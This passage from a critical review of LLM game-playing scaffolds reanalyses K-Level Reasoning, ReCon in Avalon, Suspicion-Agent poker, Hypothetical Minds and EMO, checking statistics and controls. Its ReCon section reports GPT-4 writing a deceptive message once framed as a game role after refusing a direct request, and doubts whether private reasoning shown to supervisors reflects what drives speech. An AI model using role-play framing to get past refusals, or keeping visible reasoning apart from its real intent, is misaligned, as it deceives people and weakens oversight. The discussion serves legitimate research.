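The margins beside the averages do not measure this uncertainty. In the two games, "±0.17" for K-R is the standard deviation across the seven types of opponent, which shows how much the score depends on the opponent. In the negotiation table, "±" refers to variation across three repetitions.

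The paper's significance tests also use types of opponent as the sample. A paired t-test on the seven rows gives p = 0.005 for K-R against chain of thought in the guessing game and 0.010 in the auction, matching the printed values. The test is a reasonable check of whether K-R's lead is consistent, since luck in individual cells would make the lead vary from row to row. But it covers only these seven types of opponent, all of them GPT-4 with different prompts.

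K-R's lead was significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was persona prompting in the auction (p = 0.074), although Zhang and colleagues write that the experiments passed the significance test. The table's p-value of 0.001 for Self-Refine in the auction also looks wrong, since the seven rows give about 0.016, which is still significant. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests on an "adaptation index". K-R's lead on it was significant over five of the six baselines in the guessing game and over none in the auction, but these results are hard to use because their list of metrics does not define the index.

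A misprint in the main table has more effect on the conclusions. The table gives chain of thought an average of 0.32 in the guessing game, but the seven numbers above it average 0.42, which also appears in the paper's table of token costs. The wrong number makes PCoT look clearly better than chain of thought and makes K-R's lead over chain of thought look about 50% larger than it was. Recomputing the averages is a quick way to find such errors. It also helps to check whether a number is possible. The auction table gives an average survival of 4.04 days over ten games, but the average of ten whole numbers can't have more than one decimal place.

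### What the direct prompt leaves out

The largest gap in the guessing game is between K-R (0.65) and a prompt that calls for almost no reasoning (0.16). That prompt is a bare request for a number, and GPT-4 answered it with about 100 tokens (word fragments) over a whole ten-round game, enough for little more than "I choose 45" each round. K-R's final question is about the target, which leads the model to calculate it.

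Persona prompting shows roughly how much the wording matters. It makes no extra calls, but reminds the model of its expertise and tells it to use it to win. The model won 0.41 of rounds with this prompt, so a few added words and the brief reasoning they prompted were enough to get about half of K-R's lead over the direct prompt.

### What the extra tokens bought

K-R makes five calls per round, while most baselines make one, and each call includes the rules and the history. Token use in the guessing game, in thousands per ten-round game, was as follows.

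| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 14.8 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 0.16 |
| Persona prompting | 18.7 | 0.6 | 19.3 | 0.41 |
| Chain of thought | 23.3 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 0.42 |
| PCoT | 30.8 | 1.3 | 32.1 | 0.40 |
| Reflexion | 39.5 | 1.2 | 40.7 | 0.24 |
| K-R | 123.4 | 1.6 | 124.9 | 0.65 |
| Self-Refine | 145.5 | 6.9 | 152.4 | 0.37 |

K-R used five times as many tokens as chain of thought, but nearly all of the extra tokens were text that the model reread in each new session. K-R's output was slightly shorter than chain of thought's, so longer reasoning cannot explain its lead.

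Self-Refine used even more tokens than K-R and won far fewer rounds. Its first draft comes from the chain-of-thought prompt, which did better on its own, so the comments and revisions seem to have made its play worse in this game. Self-Refine also attributes its advice to a game expert, as K-R does with its predictions, so neither extra calls nor the expert label is enough to produce K-R's score.

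Extra computation may still have contributed to the gains, because Self-Refine is a poor test of what the same amount of computation could achieve without simulated opponents. Its feedback sometimes includes bad advice that leads the model to abandon a good answer. In one printed example, the model first chooses 40, the simulated expert rules out all numbers below 40, and the model moves up to 56. In this game, a player can safely rule out only numbers above 80, since the target can never be higher.

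K-R may also gain from repeated sampling, since the errors in its four predictions partly cancel. A method that sampled several answers without modeling opponents would have some of the same advantage.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Four controls would separate these explanations.

1. An equal token budget, spent well. The program could ask for five chains of thought per round and submit the median number. That would use about 125.5 thousand tokens per guessing game, almost exactly K-R's total. In the auction, three chains would use 90 thousand, against 91.6 thousand for K-R.
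2. The same question. Every method should get K-R's final question, with the sentence about the expert's predictions removed for the baselines.
3. Uninformative predictions in place of the simulated ones. Random numbers from 1 to 100 are a weak version of this control in the first round, because they average about 50, as the simulated predictions roughly do. Predictions taken from the same round of a different game would be better. They preserve the general downward trend but contain nothing about the opponents at the table.
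4. Enough independent games. Detecting a difference between win rates of 0.65 and 0.55 with 80% probability takes about 380 independent rounds per method. If ρ is 0.2, that means about 105 ten-round games.

The NAACL version of the paper includes none of them. It repeats the result tables from the later preprint by Zhang and colleagues, including the 0.32, and moves a Prisoner's Dilemma test from the appendix into the main text.

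Other research shows why the controls matter, although none of it tests K-R. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies, taking into account how much compute each used. Chain of thought with self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, often matched or beat more complicated strategies. Those tests included mathematics problems, where the correct answer is the same for every sample. In the guessing game, repeated sampling would make the model's choice steadier but would not necessarily help it anticipate how far the other players' guesses will drop, so it might close less of the gap.

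Another way to control for the number of calls is to change what a scaffold does with them. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which describes an agent that forms hypotheses about other players' strategies, includes a version that still makes a separate call for each reasoning step but no longer evaluates or refines the hypotheses. A similar control for K-R would keep the four extra calls but use them for something other than predicting the opponents' next moves.

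*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports sensitivity to prompt framing as a central result, and describes one of its comparisons, with ten games per cell, as underpowered. In one game with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 78% of the responses from the model Kimi K2 were empty because hidden reasoning had used up the tokens. The software recorded each empty response as a defection, so the failures looked like a strategy. Researchers who match budgets should therefore vary the number of samples instead of cutting answers short, and should count failed responses separately. K-R's auction software records a bid of 0 when it finds no bid, so those cases should also be counted separately.

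Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) come closest to the third control in *Beyond Successful Play*. They had models play repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents whose beliefs were known exactly. In one test, they gave a model trained by reinforcement learning either the opponent's true beliefs or shuffled ones. The true beliefs did not clearly improve its predictions, although some of its moves changed. Correct beliefs raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best available move from 66.7% to 96.3%, over 54 decisions from six matches. A capable model can thus use good information about an opponent to make better moves, as K-R's final call must do. Xie and colleagues also calculate their margins of error by resampling whole matches, which accounts for the dependence between rounds. Resampling K-R's results this way would require only the records of the original games, but testing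 shuffled predictions would require new games.

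## Recursive contemplation in the game of Avalon

K-Level Reasoning requires a move to predict, which a conversation often lacks. Speakers care about how others will take what they hear. Wang, Liu and colleagues built recursive contemplation (ReCon) for this situation and tested it on the board game Avalon in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023). The later version, *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (2024), is the better source for results because it adds baselines, significance tests and a second benchmark.

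### The rules of Avalon

In the six-player game, each player secretly receives a role. Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants of Arthur are good, while Morgana and the Assassin are evil and know each other. Merlin knows who the evil players are. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, and the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If a majority approves, the team members secretly support or sabotage the quest. Good players must support it, and a single sabotage makes it fail. Evil wins after three failed quests. After three successful quests, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is. Evil wins if the guess is right, and good wins if it is wrong.

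Merlin's side needs his knowledge to keep evil players off the teams, but the more openly he uses it, the easier he is to identify.

### One turn, step by step

Let H be the discussion so far, I the private information that comes with a player's role, and G the player's latest guess at everyone's roles. A turn in ReCon then goes as follows:

1. The model updates its guess of the roles: G′ = LLM(H, I, G). The prompt tells it to use the results of past quests and to mark each guess as certain or unknown. The program keeps G′ for the next turn.
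2. The model thinks in private: T = LLM(H, I, G′).
3. It drafts a speech: S = LLM(T, G′, H, I).
4. It considers how the other roles, good and evil, would perceive the draft: O = LLM(S, I, H).
5. It revises both the thought and the speech: T′, S′ = LLM(T, S, H, O, I).
6. The program adds S′ to the discussion, and the other players see only that.

A turn uses four prompts for the five steps, because steps 2 and 3 share one prompt that asks for a private part and a public part. Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 "formulation contemplation" and steps 4 and 5 "refinement contemplation". Step 1 is their first-order perspective step, and step 4 is their second-order one.

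In the paper's example, Player 6 is Merlin and Player 1 is Morgana, who has asked to join the quest and already convinced another player. Merlin notes privately that Player 1 is evil and that he should be careful, but his draft speech mentions "Player 1's evil" while agreeing to let her join. A good player who states this as a fact is almost certainly Merlin. He notices the problem in step 4, and his final speech only calls Player 1 a bit suspicious after the previous failed quest, which any player could have said. The revision also improves his plan, since he now tries to keep Player 1 off the team.

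A developer rebuilding the scaffold should be careful with the printed prompts, which are condensed. The step 5 prompt includes the instruction "Keep role hint in public dialogue". If Merlin followed this literally, he would leave hints about his role in what he says publicly, which the step is supposed to prevent.

### How this differs from level-k play

ReCon has one step for each order of perspective and stops at two, so a developer who wanted a third would have to write a new prompt. Despite its name, it does not call itself repeatedly the way K-R does. Step 4 of ReCon predicts a reaction to a speech, whereas K-R predicts a move. In step 5, the model is prompted to improve the speech without comparing the payoffs of different versions.

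The first-order step is also simpler than its name suggests. The model is prompted to guess the other players' roles, although Wang and colleagues describe the step as inferring what others might be thinking. Guessing hidden facts from evidence about particular players is closer to opponent modelling than to perspective-taking.

Step 4 has a weakness that K-R's separate sessions can avoid. The call that predicts how others will interpret the speech also receives the speaker's role and private information. A model playing Merlin has to judge how obvious its role is to players who don't have that information, and it may overlook a hint or see one where nobody else would. A developer could instead open a new session for the Assassin, provide only the public discussion and the draft, and ask who Merlin is. Step 4 also doesn't receive the role guesses from step 1, so it predicts how an Assassin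 would react without considering which player is probably the Assassin.

Stopping at two orders matters in Avalon because the meaning of a hint depends on what listeners expect from Merlin. Wang and colleagues criticise a model playing Percival for failing to work out that a player who proposed a team of Merlin and Morgana must be Morgana. They reason that Merlin, who knows the evil players, would never propose such a team. But elsewhere they praise a ReCon Merlin for including the Assassin in his proposed team as cover. If Merlins do this, Percival's deduction no longer works, and if Assassins expect it, the cover fails too. A player would need at least one more order of perspective to take this into account. Including the Assassin also puts the quest at risk, because the Assassin can sabotage it. In the printed example, Merlin's revised team is the same four players that the leader had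 already proposed.

### Results against chain of thought

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on the good side against an evil team that used chain of thought. In tests on the evil side, which has an advantage, the good team used ReCon. ReCon won more often than the baselines of direct prompting, chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts, which generates several lines of reasoning and evaluates them. They could not run ReCon on Meta's Llama 2 because the model did not follow the required answer format.

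In the best-known result, the good team won 83.3% of games with recursive contemplation, compared with 15.0% with chain of thought. The 83.3% also appears in a table on speaking style, where it falls to 77.8% when the agents are asked for human-like speech and to 70.0% when they are also asked for human-like thoughts. Wang and colleagues don't name the model or the opponent in that table, but in another table the same figure belongs to a combination of GPT-3.5, which wrote the first thoughts and drafts, and GPT-4, which revised them. Judging by the paper's general set-up, the opponent was an evil team using chain of thought, the baseline they ran on GPT-3.5.

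Part of the improvement therefore comes from using a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues ran chain of thought entirely on GPT-4, it won 40.0% of its games. ReCon's lead over this baseline is still large, at 43 points instead of 68.

The paper doesn't give the number of games behind these percentages, but they fit samples of about 20. For example, 83.3% is 15 wins in 18 games, and 15.0% is 3 in 20. Those counts would also give roughly the printed significance value for this comparison, 0.00003. With 15 wins in 18 games, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 61% to 94%. The differences in the speaking-style table are at most two or three games, so they don't show that a human-like style hurts.

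The paper reports the good side's win rates with Anthropic's Claude 2 at two sample sizes. The table below gives these rates and the p-values for each GPT version compared with chain of thought.

| Version | Claude 2, about 20 games | Claude 2, about 40 games | GPT, good side (p) | GPT, evil side (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 47.4% | 45.0% | – | – |
| ReCon without the role guess (step 1) | 55.0% | 52.6% | 0.032 | 0.011 |
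| ReCon without the reception question (step 4) | 63.2% | 60.0% | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| ReCon without formulation (steps 1–3) | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| ReCon without refinement (steps 4–5) | 75.0% | 63.9% | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| Full ReCon | 78.9% | 73.7% | 0.00003 | 0.0016 |

Claude played better than GPT-3.5 without ReCon and gained less from it, about 29 percentage points at the larger sample size. These results isolate ReCon's effect better because ReCon and the baseline ran on the same model. If the percentages represent 28 wins in 38 games and 18 in 40, the difference has a p-value of about 0.01.

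The evil team's instructions may have made ReCon's task easier. Evil players were told to sabotage quests by default, even at the risk of exposing themselves. They were also told to get one evil player, and ideally only one, onto each quest team. Following these instructions produces failed quests, which are the evidence the model is told to use in step 1. Humans playing evil often let an early quest succeed to gain trust, so ReCon's role guesses would probably be less accurate against them.

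### When both teams use ReCon

In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues compare games in which both teams use the same method. When both teams used chain of thought, good won 15.0% of games and evil won 85.0%. When both used ReCon, they report that good won 19.4% and evil won 70.6%, which add up to only 90%. Avalon has no draws, and neither version of the paper mentions unfinished games.

The 19.4% is most likely a misprint for 29.4%. An evil win rate of 70.6% is 12 wins in 17 games, which leaves 5 wins, or 29.4%, for good. The significance tests also support the 70.6%. If chain of thought won 3 of 18 games as the evil team against ReCon, which won the other 15, then comparing that record with 12 wins in 17 gives a p-value of about 0.0013, close to the paper's 0.0016. An evil win rate of 80.6%, which would match the 19.4%, would give a p-value several times smaller.

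| Good team | Evil team | Games won by good |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Chain of thought | 15.0% |
| Chain of thought, all GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 40.0% |
| ReCon | Chain of thought | 83.3% |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% as printed, probably 29.4% |

With either number, the good team's win rate fell by more than 50 percentage points when the evil team received the same scaffold, although the good team hadn't changed. The 83.3% therefore depends heavily on the evil team having no comparable help, so it is a poor guide to how well ReCon detects deception by a capable opponent. Someone building an agent to resist scammers, for example, would have to assume that some scammers use a scaffold too. The drop doesn't mean the gain was illusory, because equal improvements should largely cancel out in a game that only one side can win.

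Wang and colleagues warn that people could use ReCon to refine deception as well as to counter it, and urge users to apply it responsibly. They also argue that ReCon is relatively more useful to the good side, based on the games in which both teams used the same method. This evidence is weak, because the printed increase in the good team's win rate, from 15.0% to 19.4%, is less than one game in 20, and even an increase to 29.4% is well within chance at these sample sizes. In the other comparisons, ReCon raised the good team's win rate by 68 points against opponents using chain of thought. It raised the evil team's by about 54 points against opponents using ReCon, so it evidently helps deceivers a great deal too.

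The authors also discuss safety training, noting that GPT-4 refused a direct request to write a message that deceives others but wrote one when told that it was Morgana in a game of Avalon. They see an advantage in ReCon's private thoughts here, since a person supervising the model can read them and discover a planned deception before it happens. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the thoughts are genuine. As evidence that they are, the authors point out that the thoughts in the game logs matched the players' interests, but this does not show that the thoughts determined what the players said.

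### Scratchpad, second draft or perspective

Unlike chain of thought, ReCon gives a model a private scratchpad, a second draft and the two perspective steps. The scratchpad alone could help a great deal in Avalon, because a model that reasons in public may reveal its role while working out what to say. In one of the paper's examples, a Merlin using chain of thought introduces a suspicion with "As Merlin". Separating thought from speech would prevent many such mistakes, even if the model didn't simulate the other players.

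The ablations roughly test whether private thinking helps by itself. Removing only the role guess keeps the private thinking, while removing formulation takes out both. If private thinking helps by itself, the first version should win more often. In about 40 games with Claude, it won slightly less often, at 52.6% compared with 57.9%. A similar comparison isolates the second draft. Claude won 60.0% of games with a second draft but no reception question, and 63.9% with neither.

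The p-values for the GPT games give approximate win rates if each version played about 20 games. On the good side, the win rates are roughly 47% without the role guess and 70% without formulation, and roughly 45% without the reception question and 50% without refinement. In all four comparisons, then, the agent did no better with a scratchpad or second draft that lacked its perspective step than with that half of the scaffold removed. This is the paper's best evidence that the perspective steps themselves help the good side, but every one of these differences could easily be chance. Even the gap between 47% and 70% is only about 1.5 standard errors.

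The pattern was different for the evil team, which won an estimated 25% of games without refinement, hardly better than with chain of thought. With a second draft but no reception question, it won about 60%, not far below the full scaffold's 70.6%. Most of the improvement seems to come from revision, perhaps because a lie needs more polishing than an honest argument. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 did the refinement, so removing that step left GPT-3.5 to play without the stronger model's help. But GPT-4's help can't fully explain the improvement, since its revisions without the reception question brought the good team no visible benefit.

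None of these versions keeps the scratchpad and second draft but leaves out both perspective steps, a comparison that would answer the question directly. Even that comparison wouldn't show why the reception question helps, because its prompt asks the model both to imagine each role's reactions and to check the draft for clues that might disclose its own role. A reminder to remove such clues might work just as well without any imagined listeners. A researcher could test this by replacing step 4 with the reminder alone and keeping the number of calls the same.

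Wang and colleagues also applied ReCon to BigTom, a set of short stories with questions about what a character believes or will do. In one story, a character thinks a pitcher contains oat milk after a coworker has replaced it with almond milk. The larger Llama 2 model in their main comparison, with 13 billion parameters, answered 74% of questions correctly with chain of thought, 73% after ReCon's first half and 84% after its second, so all of the gain came from the second half. The questions have correct answers and there is no one to deceive, so the improvement can't come from hiding a role. But this test doesn't separate the effect of the second draft from that of the perspective step either.

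### What GPT-4 preferred, and why it is a weak judge

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the agents' speeches, since win rates don't show what changed in them. They took situations from 20 games and used four methods to generate more than 2,300 responses, one per method for each situation. For each pair of responses, GPT-4 chose the better one on six criteria: concealment of private information, logic, contribution to the team's success, persuasiveness, useful information and creativity. It preferred ReCon's responses to those from chain of thought on all six.

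Persuasiveness was the weak point. Versions with private contemplation scored lower on it, relative to versions without, than the researchers expected. They concluded from the game logs that a model that thinks first speaks more concisely and makes fewer rousing statements, such as a promise to triumph over evil together. The lower score may reflect a real disadvantage in a game where players have to win votes. It may also reflect the judge's taste, since nobody measured whether the rousing statements changed any votes.

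Adding the role guess to a version without refinement lowered the concealment score. Adding the reception question to a version without formulation also lowered it, even though that question's prompt explicitly asks whether the speech gives anything away. Wang and colleagues conclude that the perspective steps need both formulation and refinement to protect private information. A developer who simplifies the scaffold to save compute can't assume that a single perspective step will improve concealment.

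To check GPT-4's judgments, 12 people who knew Avalon reviewed 216 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4 in 73% of them. But the survey form showed them GPT-4's scores and asked how far they agreed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen independently. Each person reviewed 18 different comparisons, so each comparison had only one reviewer and the results don't show how often people agree with one another. The paper's significance test compares the 73% with an even split, which is a weak standard for a judge.

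As in SOTOPIA-hard, GPT-4 may favour its own writing. It revised ReCon's speeches in the main experiments. If the researchers used the same combination of models here, GPT-4 was comparing text it had edited with text by GPT-3.5.

A speech can also look better without leading to better play. In one of the paper's showcase examples, ReCon's Percival responds to a proposed team that includes Player 1, the Assassin. A previous quest with Players 1, 2 and 3 had failed because of one sabotage. Percival reasons that Players 1 and 2 had succeeded together before Player 3 joined them, so he suspects Player 3 and calls the proposed team reasonable. The paper praises his logic and his care in hiding Merlin's identity. But the role list above the speech shows that Player 3 was a Loyal Servant, and that Percival had just supported a team with the saboteur on it.

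### Tests by other teams

Other researchers have used ReCon as a baseline for their own agents, so they had little reason to tune it. Their results are still useful because they include opponents and comparisons that the original experiments lacked.

*Strategist* (Light, Cai et al., 2024) tested an adapted version of ReCon in Avalon against its own agent, which combines strategies written by a language model with a search through possible moves. ReCon won 38.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for ReAct, a simpler method that writes out its reasoning and then acts. ReCon also used about 246 tokens per round, compared with 56 for ReAct.

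In Werewolf, another game of hidden roles, two werewolves kill a player each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to vote out. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had five kinds of agent play the seven-player version against an agent they had trained for the game. They used Meta's Llama 3 8B as the base model and ran 100 games per side.

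| Method | Games won as werewolves | Games won as villagers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58% | 16% | 38% |
| ReCon | 60% | 16% | 38% |
| Trained agent | 73% | 27% | 50% |

ReAct is a good comparison for ReCon because its single prompt gives the model a private scratchpad, separate from the final statement, but leaves out the perspective steps and the second draft. It did as well as ReCon, though samples of this size could hide a difference of about 10 points. Xu and colleagues also changed ReCon's prompts to fit the new game, and a model with 8 billion parameters may be too weak to predict how others will react. Still, ReCon's large advantage in the original Avalon games did not appear in the new game.

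Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) returned to Avalon with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. They left out Merlin and the other special roles, so the game had four ordinary good players and two evil ones. Each pairing played 20 games. The table shows how often the good team won when all players on a team used the same method. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, played without ReCon.

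| Good team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |

As the good team, ReCon did about as well as o4-mini and much worse than DeepSeek-R1. Its published average of 43% includes an 80% win rate against opponents who played at random. Against another ReCon team, it won only 3 of 20 games, which again shows how little the scaffold helps the good side when the evil side has it too. As the evil team, ReCon was the hardest opponent for all four methods, which fits the warning about deceivers. But Rahimirad and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 without ReCon, so ReCon's success as the evil team may be due to the model. The rules also put ReCon's good team at a disadvantage because, without Merlin, good players have no secret knowledge to hide, which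 removes one of the main purposes of step 4.

GRAIL, the researchers' own agent, also used GPT-4.1 in these games, so its lead over ReCon can't come from a stronger language model. Unlike ReCon, GRAIL guesses roles with a probabilistic model outside the language model, which calculates how likely each player is to be evil and can enforce facts such as there being exactly two evil players. The language model reads the discussion for further clues and writes the messages. GRAIL has no second-order step. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced the members of a ReCon team with GRAIL agents one at a time, the team's average win rate against ReCon and o4-mini rose from 20% to 23%, 43%, 65% and 68%.

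This suggests that ReCon's good team loses many games because it misjudges who is evil at step 1. The comparison isn't quite fair to prompting, because GRAIL's probabilities come from a network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games. The researchers found, however, that 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough. A developer with access to such records could replace only ReCon's role guess and keep its later steps.

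## Building and testing hypotheses about a particular opponent

GRAIL learned how players behave from thousands of recorded games. An agent that meets the same opponent many times has more specific evidence in that opponent's past moves. K-R copies those moves into the prompt and asks the model what it would do in the opponent's position, without asking it to state what it infers about the opponent. Several other scaffolds make the model write down a theory of the opponent, such as "this player folds whenever the public card doesn't help", and revise it as the game goes on. A written theory can describe a player who reasons very differently from the model, and a program can check it against the opponent's next moves.

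### Reading habits from past hands

In *Suspicion-Agent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and the dealer turns up one public card. A player whose card matches the public card wins. Otherwise, the player with the higher card wins. Players win or lose between 1 and 14 chips per hand.

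The scaffold turns the state of the game into plain text and then takes the model through three steps:

1. The model reads the record of earlier hands and describes how the opponent tends to bet with each card. The program adds the opponent's card to this record at the end of every hand.
2. From that description and the betting so far, the model assigns a probability to each card the opponent may hold.
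3. It lists several plans, predicts how the opponent would respond to them with each possible card, estimates the chances of winning, and chooses an action.

Guo and colleagues compare three versions. In plain planning, the agent reviews past hands for lessons but treats all the opponent's actions as equally likely. First-order planning uses the steps above. In second-order planning, step 1 also asks the agent to consider when its own actions influence the opponent and what the opponent, who sees only those actions, has probably concluded about the agent's habits. This adds lines to the prompt but requires no recursive calls. As in ReCon, the first-order step is mostly opponent modelling, and the agent considers what the opponent thinks only in the second-order version.

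Over 100 hands against DMC, a program trained by playing against itself, plain planning lost 72 chips, first-order planning lost 26 and second-order planning won 24. Each order added about half a chip per hand. If the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 4 chips, a modest guess for this game, each total has a standard error of 40 chips and the difference between two totals has a standard error of about 57. The full gain of 96 chips is only 1.7 standard errors, and 100 hands are too few to tell how much of it came from each order.

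The toughest opponent was CFR+, an algorithm that computes a strategy close to the Nash equilibrium. Suspicion-Agent lost 89 chips to it with plain planning and 22 with second-order planning. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent if the players alternate seats, so the agent could at best have broken even, whatever its hypothesis about CFR+. A second test removed the luck of the deal by having both sides play the same cards from both seats. In that test, Suspicion-Agent lost 15 chips to CFR+ over 100 hands and won 47 from DMC.

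Opponent modelling helps against players with habits to exploit. CFR+ won 21, 8 and 15 chips from the trained programs NFSP, DQN and DMC, while Suspicion-Agent won 142, 45 and 24. Suspicion-Agent won by far the most from NFSP, which always called and never folded. Guo and colleagues report a narrower average lead for Suspicion-Agent over CFR+, 47 chips to 38, but the two averages cover different opponents. The CFR+ average includes 126 chips won from a version of Suspicion-Agent running on the weaker GPT-3.5.

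The agent's betting also changed with its opponent. It raised more against CFR+, which folds weak hands, and least against DQN, which never folds. This is sensible because a bluff works only if the opponent folds. But the second-order version also raised more than the other two versions overall. Testing a plain-planning agent with an added instruction to bluff more would show how much of the gain requires a theory of the opponent.

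### Scoring a hypothesis by its predictions

Suspicion-Agent rewrites its description of the opponent as it plays more hands, but unlike the agent in *Hypothetical Minds*, it doesn't test whether the description predicts anything. The main test environment in *Hypothetical Minds* is a grid world where two players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then challenge each other. Neither can see what the other has collected, so each must predict it.

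After an encounter, the model writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, having seen the best earlier ones so that it can improve on them. It then predicts the opponent's next choice separately under each of the leading hypotheses, five by default. When the real choice becomes known, the program sets r to 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and updates the hypothesis's value V:

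V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Once a hypothesis's value reaches 0.7, the agent accepts it, plans around it and stops generating new hypotheses. If none does, the agent uses the newest one.

A hypothesis's value rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so it needs four in a row to pass the threshold. One mistake always sends it back below the threshold, since even a value of 1 falls to 0.4. The agent can therefore drop a theory quickly when the opponent changes strategy, which is difficult with K-R's growing history.

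The same rule works badly when an opponent acts partly at random. If a hypothesis is right a fraction p of the time, its value averages 2p − 1 in the long run, which exceeds 0.7 only if p is above 85%. Suppose an opponent plays rock 70% of the time at random. The correct hypothesis predicts rock, is right 70% of the time and has an average value of 0.4. The agent will accept it after a lucky run and soon drop it, although the best response is to play paper every time.

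Passing the threshold is also weaker evidence for a hypothesis when the opponent has few options. With three equally likely choices, a hypothesis that predicts no better than chance has a 1/81 probability of getting four predictions right. With two choices, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability is 1/16. If five such hypotheses made independent predictions in a two-choice game, at least one would pass its first four tests 28% of the time.

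The researchers tested the agent with GPT-4 on four games, running five episodes for each type of opponent or partner. The most useful baseline is PlanReAct, which shares the agent's other components and prompts but plans without hypotheses. The table shows the average reward across each game's scenarios. It also includes Reflexion, one of K-R's baselines.

| Game | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion |
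|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 |
| Shared cooking task | 3 | 518 | 384 | 365 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 |

The gain was largest when the opponent followed a simple rule and a correct prediction made the best response obvious. Against a player that always chose paper, the agent earned 59.6 and PlanReAct 13.0. Against one that countered the agent's previous choice, they earned 23.2 and 21.1, a difference well within the margin of error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hypotheses added little on average, and OPRE, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 48.8, higher than any of the language model agents. The researchers think this was partly because the agent often crossed the map for resources it could have collected nearby.

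Experiments in the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors tested which of the agent's components mattered by removing some of them. Splitting the reasoning into separate calls worked better than asking for everything in one. Scoring the hypotheses raised rewards further, to an average of more than 10 against every type of opponent. Refinement, which shows the model its best earlier hypotheses, helped most against the opponent that countered the agent's last choice, a rule that is hard to guess from scratch. A version that kept scoring and refinement but dropped the prompts about the opponent's strategy did well against opponents that adapt and poorly against those that never change. In one failure printed in the paper, against an opponent that only played rock, this version wrote a long, generic plan about staying unpredictable.

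Without scoring, the agent relies on its latest hypothesis, and GPT-4 sometimes found the right one and then replaced it. Most of the benefit of scoring came simply from keeping earlier hypotheses. Tracking more than three added little, and tracking more than five may have hurt performance.

Rewards were near zero before the agent accepted a hypothesis and high afterwards. Part of this rise follows from the method, because the agent accepts a hypothesis after a run of correct predictions, and a player who predicts correctly in rock-paper-scissors usually wins. The comparison with the unscored version is better evidence, since both versions faced the same opponents.

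### One model for each opponent

When an agent faces several opponents, its hypotheses about them have to be consistent with each other. *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Zhang and Lu, 2025) addresses this with a scaffold called EMO. Each opponent's "model" is a set of prompts and a record, and involves no training.

EMO was tested with GPT-4 in Avalon and in the party game Who Is the Undercover. In the party game, four players get one word, such as "manga", and the fifth gets a similar one, such as "animation". Nobody knows who has the different word. The players take turns describing their words and then vote on whom to eliminate.

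After an opponent speaks, the model assigned to that opponent guesses their role and likely words. It then checks the guess against the description and revises it, twice. Next, a central validator compares the guesses for all opponents, checks them against the rules and requests further revisions, also twice. In one example, two models each identify their player as the undercover one. The game has only one undercover player, so the validator requests a revision. EMO relies on the language model to detect such conflicts, whereas GRAIL enforces this kind of constraint with probabilities.

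EMO's feedback comes from the model evaluating its own guess. The program doesn't track how well each theory predicts later behaviour, so a plausible but wrong theory can remain in use as long as it breaks no rule.

Yu and colleagues added EMO to five reasoning methods, and their charts show higher win rates in both games. These comparisons don't equalise computation. Going by the algorithm's steps, EMO makes about nine calls each time an opponent acts, on top of the agent's own reasoning. A fairer test replaces the separate opponent models with one model of all the opponents. The table gives win rates over 100 games of Who Is the Undercover.

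| Reasoning method | Regular player, separate models | Regular player, one model | Undercover, separate models | Undercover, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 27% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Self-consistency | 49% | 36% | 47% | 53% |
| Multi-agent debate | 49% | 46% | 73% | 60% |
| Reflexion | 27% | 22% | 39% | 38% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 35% | 30% | 43% | 36% |

Players with separate opponent models won more often than players with a single one in nine of the ten comparisons, by 4.8 percentage points on average. No single difference is clearly larger than chance could produce, but the average is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. The reasoning method made a larger difference than the number of opponent models. An undercover player that used debate and a single opponent model won 60% of its games, four times as many as one that used chain of thought and separate models.

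Avalon allows a more direct check, because the Assassin's guess at Merlin's identity can be scored separately from the rest of the game. The Assassin guessed correctly 59 to 71% of the time without EMO, depending on the reasoning method, and 89 to 92% of the time with it. But when the agent played Merlin, it escaped the Assassin only 16 to 18% of the time, with or without EMO. EMO improves the agent's guesses about other players' secrets but has no step for estimating what they have guessed about the agent, so it can't be expected to help a player hide. ReCon's reception question addresses this gap.

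### A graph of the opponent's decision

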